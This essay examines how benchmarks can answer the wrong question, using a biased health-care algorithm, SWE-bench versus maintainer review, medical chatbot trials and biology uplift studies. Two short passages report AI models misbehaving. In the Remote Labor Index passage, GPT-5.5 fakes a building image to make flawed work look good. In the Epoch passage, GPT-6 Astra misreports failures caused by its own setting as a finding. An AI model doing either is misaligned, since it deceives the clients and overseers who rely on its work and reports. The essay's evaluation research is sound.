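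The researchers found the problem because they had the algorithm's scores, its prediction target and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely have all three for a commercial algorithm. With only each patient's score and race, this team would have seen that Black patients had slightly higher scores on average, and might have concluded that the algorithm favored them.

### What changing the target did

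Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They trained each on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the roughly 3 percent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

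| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, although neither algorithm used race. The patients chosen by predicted illness also had about 40 percent more of the chronic conditions than those chosen by predicted cost, a difference the researchers understate when they describe the three algorithms' performance as otherwise notably similar. A hospital that cared about illness could have seen the advantage of predicting illness without looking at race, if it had evaluated the algorithms on illness.

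The paper's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation. According to its abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This required knowing each patient's race and actual number of conditions. An algorithm that predicts future health without using race has neither, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

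### Whether cost was the wrong target

The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues accept. Insurance claims record cost well, sicker patients usually cost more, and one purpose of the program was to save money. But even a hospital that only wanted to save money would need to know how much the program could reduce each patient's costs. The program could save money by preventing a $20,000 hospital stay, but not on a $100,000 operation that was unavoidable.

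The same objection applies to predicting illness. The program should go to the patients who will benefit most from it, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Suppose one patient will have eight flare-ups of chronic illness next year and the program could prevent one of them, while another will have four and the program could prevent two. An algorithm that predicts illness perfectly would select the first patient, but the second would benefit more.

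Developers could reduce this problem by randomly offering the program to some eligible patients and estimating which kinds of patients improved most. That would take longer than changing the target, and estimates of benefit for small groups would be imprecise. Until someone does this, the number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy. It is closer to need than cost is, but the hospital's records do not show how closely it tracks benefit.

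### After the study

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after completing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same patients and input information, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

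The researchers began working unpaid with the company to develop a better predictor for a later version of the algorithm. According to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered other organizations free help removing bias from health care algorithms.

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It required health programs that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2019 algorithm used age and sex, so such a search should have found it. But a list of its inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the bias came from what the algorithm predicted.

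### Wrong units and wrong outcomes

In both health cases, unlike Kimball's, the mistake comes at the first of the five steps that Sarvet and colleagues describe, the choice of what to estimate. The two cases need different corrections. A researcher who studies the residents of one city to explain its rate of homelessness has the right outcome but compares the wrong units. More information about those residents will not show the effect of a shortage they all share, so the researcher needs data from other cities or other years. The algorithm's developers were right to compare individual patients, because the program had to choose among them, but they predicted the wrong outcome. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients, and comparing these with the scores revealed the error.

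## Coding benchmarks and work that people would accept

Developers of AI models often measure programming ability with SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software projects. It checks whether a model's solution passes automated tests. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also want code that other people can read and change. A high score can therefore be correct and still mislead anyone who wants to know how much of a model's work maintainers would accept.

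### How SWE-bench scores a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) that one of 12 Python projects has already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything they cover. The model completes the task only if every test passes.

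One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function nthroot_mod finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The model has to find the cause in the code and add the missing case.

SWE-bench came out in 2023. In August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that became the standard version. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but said it concentrates on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

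The answered question is whether a patch passes these tests. The intended question is whether the project's maintainers would accept it and whether it would save them work. The share of patches that maintainers would accept is

P(accept) = P(pass) × P(accept | pass) + P(fail) × P(accept | fail)

The benchmark reports only P(pass). If maintainers accepted every patch that passed and rejected every patch that failed, P(pass) would equal P(accept), and the score would be the answer to the first part of the intended question.

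### Reviewing the whole patch

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two judgments on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. Each issue had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and ran the tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. Its solutions passed 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

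METR's staff then examined 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. The table gives the share of patches with each problem.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
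| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed the tests were much more likely to get the main functionality right, but they had the other problems about as often as patches that failed.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no good ones about 6 percent of the time. The reviewers also did not maintain these projects, and both projects have higher standards for documentation and testing than most software projects.

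METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 patches, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Writing the change from scratch took 78 minutes on average. On these rough figures, even patches that were unfit to merge could have saved about half an hour each. But instructing the model and reading its code also take time, and in an earlier METR trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools on issues like these. The acceptance rate therefore does not show whether the patches save work.

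### Asking the maintainers

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a change submitted to a project for review. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

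The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by the human programmers who had originally resolved the issues. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers now accepted only 68 percent of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate got an adjusted rate of 50 percent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

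These two gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so P(accept | fail) is zero and the formula gives

0.58 × 0.39 ≈ 0.23

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Under those assumptions, about 58 percent of the passing patches deserved to be merged. If maintainers instead accept one bad patch in ten, the figure falls to 51 percent. METR summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

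The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not resolve the issue or broke other parts of the project. Better tests could have detected these failures. Other patches worked, but the maintainers rejected them for being too long or ignoring the project's conventions. More tests of what the code does would not catch these problems.

The choice between tests and maintainers' judgments can affect how models compare. GPT-5's patches had substantially lower code quality than those of the Anthropic models. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was longer than Claude 4 Opus's based on the tests (39 minutes against 35), but shorter based on the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much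 in length, so the reversal is only suggestive.

The benchmark can also miss progress. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 63 passing patches in the study, barely more than Claude 4 Opus's 60. METR found that the newer model had mainly improved in code quality, which a maintainer would notice but the score does not measure.

It is unclear whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

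The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested is more than a year older than the leading models of November 2026, so subtracting the 24 points from a current score is not justified.

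### Faulty tests and leaked answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, for different reasons from METR's. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, is to change how diagrams show type information. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that gives the function another name would fail. In another 26 tasks,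 the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these is the SymPy task, whose tests cover three separate issues, so a model that correctly adds the missing zero can still fail.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the projects are public and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

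Both problems make scores inaccurate for the question the benchmark actually tests. The faulty tests reject patches that work, which makes scores too low. The leaked answers let a model pass by remembering a fix, so its scores overstate how well it would do on new issues. Engineers can rewrite the faulty tests, and they can replace the leaked tasks with new ones that they keep private. The maintainers' objections to code quality would remain after both repairs.

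Better tests could widen the gap that METR found. Suppose a model fixes 70 percent of the issues and maintainers would accept 40 percent of its patches, but the benchmark gives it 60 percent because some tests are too strict. Correcting the tests would raise the score to 70 percent, which is the true share of issues fixed but is further from the share of patches that maintainers would accept.

METR and OpenAI disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR asked maintainers about 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's figure was 82 of 138 tasks. METR's patches were not a random sample, and they came from three of the 12 projects. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flaws are more likely. It also looked for tests that would reject correct solutions, whether or not a model had written one. If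 METR's figure is too low, some of the patches it counted as rejections were acceptable, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An audit then found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some had the same faults as before, and others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones, which contributed at least 10 points.

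The strongest models are now compared on newer benchmarks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2. The previous version of Fable had scored 56.3. These scores are lower than the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but a harder benchmark is not necessarily closer to what maintainers want.

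### What the benchmarks are good for

Anyone can rerun a benchmark like SWE-bench on each new model, and its tests apply the same standard every time. Review by maintainers is expensive and less consistent. Maintainers rejected 32 percent of patches that their own projects had once accepted, so a single decision is a noisy measure of quality. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the larger gap for pytest could be due to the project's standards or to that reviewer's own strictness.

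This is the choice between accuracy and relevance that Hamming described, and the right choice depends on what the score is for. A test that overstates the performance of two versions of a model equally is good enough for comparing them. Someone who wants to know how many patches a project will accept also needs the score itself to be accurate.

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects in which human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of the projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The researchers also tried AI judges, which ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its real score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5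 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and an evaluator would have to open the 3D model to notice that it was flawed.

The scores have also risen along with real ability. In METR's study, the newest model did best both on the tests and with the maintainers. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for progress without a benchmark by studying 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI's public Codex project merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI tools. In a small but growing fraction of cases, one contributor's work from a single day was estimated to need more than 24 hours. This measure counts only changes the project accepted, but the hours are AI estimates and OpenAI has strong reasons to use AI heavily.

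### Equal scores and unequal work

A ranking may be correct but answer the wrong question. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable, and no model met the full standard on any task.

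Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round held in October. Six models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

The leaders of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the grading criteria. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if all the calculations were correct,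 the experiment had measured the effect of Astra's own setting.

Automatically scored tests rarely include the decision that went wrong there. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Users described a similar contrast in reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Several praised the model for difficult mathematics, but at Every, a company of 30 people, nobody who tried it switched back to it.

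A single index can also hide differences between the benchmarks it includes. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Some of the disagreement between an index and real work may therefore come from how the index weights its benchmarks, and a buyer can reduce that part by looking at the scores for the relevant field.

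The 17-point difference is less certain than it looks if the November round was as small as October's. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points, so 17 points is about 2.3 standard errors. All the tasks also come from one research group. A company that wanted help with proofs might well find Astra the better choice.

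How much the gap matters also depends on the decision. In November, neither model was good enough for an employer to hand over a task without supervision, but 17 points could mean much less work for an employer with staff to correct the results. The exception was a basic chart-making exercise, which Epoch had already removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

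### From accepted changes to released software

A merged patch is an intermediate product, because users benefit when a project releases something they want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

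At the top of that range, a team that used to make 100 changes and 10 releases a year would now make 280 changes and 13 releases, or about 22 changes per release instead of 10. The releases might be larger or better. They might also contain more small corrections, or the team might be starting features it never finishes. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users, and faster coding does not necessarily speed up that work.

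Downloads did not rise to match the coding activity either. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the releases had not become much more valuable. People have limited time for new software, and a security fix can be worth a lot to existing users without attracting any new ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) had a more favorable result. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise. If most of the extra changes had been broken, that share should have risen.

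The number of reverted changes can double even if the share stays the same. A firm that reverts 2 percent of its changes undoes 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000. A steady share is also weak evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, and reviewers with twice as many changes to read may notice fewer of them. Developers can meet the order to double output by splitting one change into two, much as Hamming's users split their ten-minute computer jobs.

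The two studies are compatible, because a firm can merge twice as many sound changes and release only a little more software. The result from He and colleagues helps a manager who worries that AI will fill the code with mistakes, while the release figures are more useful to one who has promised customers new products.

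## Testing a model alone when the question is about its users

Medical benchmarks score the answers that a language model gives on its own, but a health service deciding whether to offer the model to the public needs to know whether people make better decisions with it than without it. Trials have found that people often don't tell the model everything relevant or follow its advice, so a high benchmark score may not mean that the model improves their decisions.

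Let M be the share of cases that the model gets right alone, U the share that people get right with its help, and C the share that similar people get right without it. A benchmark estimates M, but the health service needs to know U − C. This difference can be large when M is modest, and zero or negative when M is almost 100 percent. Estimating it requires a trial with a control group.

### The Oxford study

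*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The paper first appeared in 2025 as a preprint titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant.

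Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom each read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a website they trusted. Each group provided 600 responses.

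The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the level of care about as well as the people with models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models named a relevant condition, those odds imply that about 47 percent of the control group did. On that estimate, U − C was about −13 points, although M was close to 95 percent.

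The drop from 94.9 to below 34.5 percent may exaggerate how much the users lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If each condition had an independent 34 percent chance of being on the list, an answer with six conditions would be correct 92 percent of the time. A model that lists more conditions than a person does would therefore score higher even without better judgment. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone chose one of five options. On that measure, the models alone were only about 13 points ahead of the participants.

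### Where the exchange broke down

The transcripts show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

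Some of the information never reached the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them.

Participants were also barely able to tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named in their answers, 38.7 percent were correct, while picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34 percent.

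The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Of the three models, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions alone, but it named a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions on average. These differences are small and partly due to chance, but they give a buyer little reason to choose a medical assistant by how well it does alone.

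### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have produced the same result. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60 percent, the approximate pass mark for people. But in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the matching scenario right. The models' scores on the questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores on the scenarios.

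The second test replaced each participant with another language model that played the patient. The 300 simulated conversations produced better results than the real ones. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time. They also varied much less than people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

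A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. The researchers checked this by fitting a line that predicted the real participants' scores from the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were not useful for predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are well below 1.

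*MedRoundsQA* (2026) argues more hopefully that the Oxford results justify interactive benchmarks with simulated patients as a step before expensive studies with people. In its own test, trainee doctors and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The trainees reached the right diagnosis in 48 percent of cases and the models in 27 percent. Unlike an exam, this kind of test can show that a model is bad at asking questions. But a developer whose model passes would still need to test it on people, because the Oxford simulation missed much of what went wrong when people used the models.

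### Trials that found a benefit

A later trial did find that a chatbot helped. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي* describes a study in Nature Health in which researchers randomly assigned 2,400 adults in China with no medical training to use either LungDiag, a chatbot for respiratory illness, or ordinary web search with its AI features switched off. People with the chatbot answered diagnosis questions correctly 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for web search. The difference was smaller on questions about how urgently the patient needed care, at 53.4 percent compared with 47.1 percent.

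LungDiag uses GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, so the better result did not come from a newer model. Its developers had added specialist knowledge about respiratory disease, but the cases and questions also differed, so comparing the two trials can't show how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot's design. Both trials used invented patients, and neither shows whether anyone's health would improve.

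*SymptomAI*, a Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested the design of the conversation more directly. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were describing their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions before giving a diagnosis. For the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers compared it with the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses. The versions that asked questions were about 28 percent more accurate on average. This supports the Oxford finding that models often lack information, and suggests that having them ask for it is a fairly simple remedy.

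But the study had no group without AI, so it can't estimate U − C. It also scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users believed after reading it. In the Oxford study, much of the loss occurred after the model had named a relevant condition, and a score like this would miss that loss.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did survey users in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They compared a chatbot that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment with a plain chatbot using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In surveys after 460 conversations, 73.8 percent of people with the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent with the plain one. Doctors who read a sample of the conversations also preferred the guided version, rating 67.2 percent of its conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6 percent of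 the plain version's. However, the doctors' and patients' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A developer who collected only one set of ratings could not have used it to predict the other, and neither set measures whether the appointment went better.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

Governments and AI developers worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous biological work, and benchmarks give them some reason to. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions.

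Zhang and colleagues gave this test and seven other sets of biology tasks to novices, who worked either with language models or with only the internet. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7 percent and novices without them scored 5.1 percent. Experts who could use the internet but not models scored 22.2 percent. Across all the tasks, models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times that of novices without models.

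As in the Oxford study, the models often did better alone than novices did with them. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5 percent and novices with models scored 42.2 percent. The novices still gained a lot from the models, so a gap between M and U does not mean that users get no benefit.

All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the set (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

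Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why high benchmark scores did not lead to more success. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. About 40 percent of the people with models never showed a model a picture of their work. It is not clear that using the models more would have helped, though, since heavier users were not significantly more successful on the one task where the researchers could test this.

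Someone worried about misuse wants to know whether a model helps novices do laboratory work. The biology question sets don't measure this when the model answers them alone, and having novices answer them at a computer still leaves out the laboratory work.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The laboratory trial did not establish whether models helped novices, though it is easy to misread as proof that they gave no help. People with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

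The trial was much less informative than its designers intended because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, and wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. At the success rate they saw without models, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial like this one would therefore miss a real doubling about 64 percent of the time, which is an error of the second kind.

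Before the results were known, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. Both numbers were much too high, but their ratio, 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore shows that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish, but not that they overestimated how much models would help.

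Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that, on a typical task, people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

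The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the people with models than of those without had completed the step. This is less striking than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the same people went on from one step to the next, so a small early lead would show up again in the later steps.

The upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 models. A government that had expected the fourfold increase in odds on the computer tasks to carry over to the laboratory would have reason to reconsider, but not to conclude that there is no increase.

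### Newer models

Developers often reply that the models tested in a trial are out of date by the time the results are published. The Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. OpenAI said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that it had phased out the model in the study and that newer ones were significantly better at answering health questions. But a doctor who worked on the study said in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that research with newer versions suggested the same problems remained.

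OpenAI is right that a result from 2024 shouldn't be used to estimate how well people do with the much stronger models of late 2026. But better medical knowledge could not have solved most of the problem in the Oxford study. The models already named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full scenario, so more knowledge could add at most about 5 points. Choosing the level of care left more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56.3 percent of the time.

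Newer models may also be better at asking questions and explaining their answers, which would address the losses in the Oxford conversations. Developers have to test this on people, because scores on exam questions can't settle it. Researchers could make such trials faster by keeping the same scenarios and recruitment methods and adding a new group whenever an important model comes out. They would also need to repeat the control group, because the search engines people use at home now often include AI answers.

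### More skilled users

People who know the subject may get more out of a model than the public does. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 medical students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The students had enough training to describe a case properly, which many of the Oxford participants could not do.

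But training doesn't always help people use a model well. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* mentions a 2024 study in which ChatGPT alone diagnosed complex cases better than doctors who could use it. A doctor who always accepted the model's answer would match its accuracy. To do better, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces. If a model is right in 86 of 100 cases, a doctor who corrects 7 of its 14 mistakes but rejects 10 of its correct answers will be right in 83.

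Telling doctors to trust the model more would reduce the second number but might also reduce the first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors whose work included assessing skin conditions answered questions with a model's help. The researchers included cases where the model was wrong and did not warn the doctors. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have.

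### What is possible in principle

A test of the model alone can still show what its users might achieve. The models' high scores in the Oxford study suggest that the scenarios contained enough information to identify a relevant condition and that the models could use it. A developer therefore has a reason to improve the conversation between user and model before giving up on the idea.

But a model's score is not always an upper limit for its users. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.8 percent with models, while the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. The novices could consult several models, search the internet and spend hours on a problem. When the goal is physical work, the score is not a lower limit either, because a person can get a correct answer from a model and still fail to carry out the work.

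Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since skilled people, or people with better tools or newer models, could achieve more. A government worried about misuse by a small expert group would learn more from testing the strongest model with the best available tools. If it wants to know how many more untrained people could succeed, it needs trials with enough untrained people to detect an increase from a very low success rate.

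### Matching the test to the decision

Exam questions let a developer easily reject a model that doesn't know enough medicine. They become less useful once every model being considered scores well, as the three in the Oxford study did. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot can then show which one gets better information from its users, and it doesn't need a group without AI. The two Google studies are useful for this.

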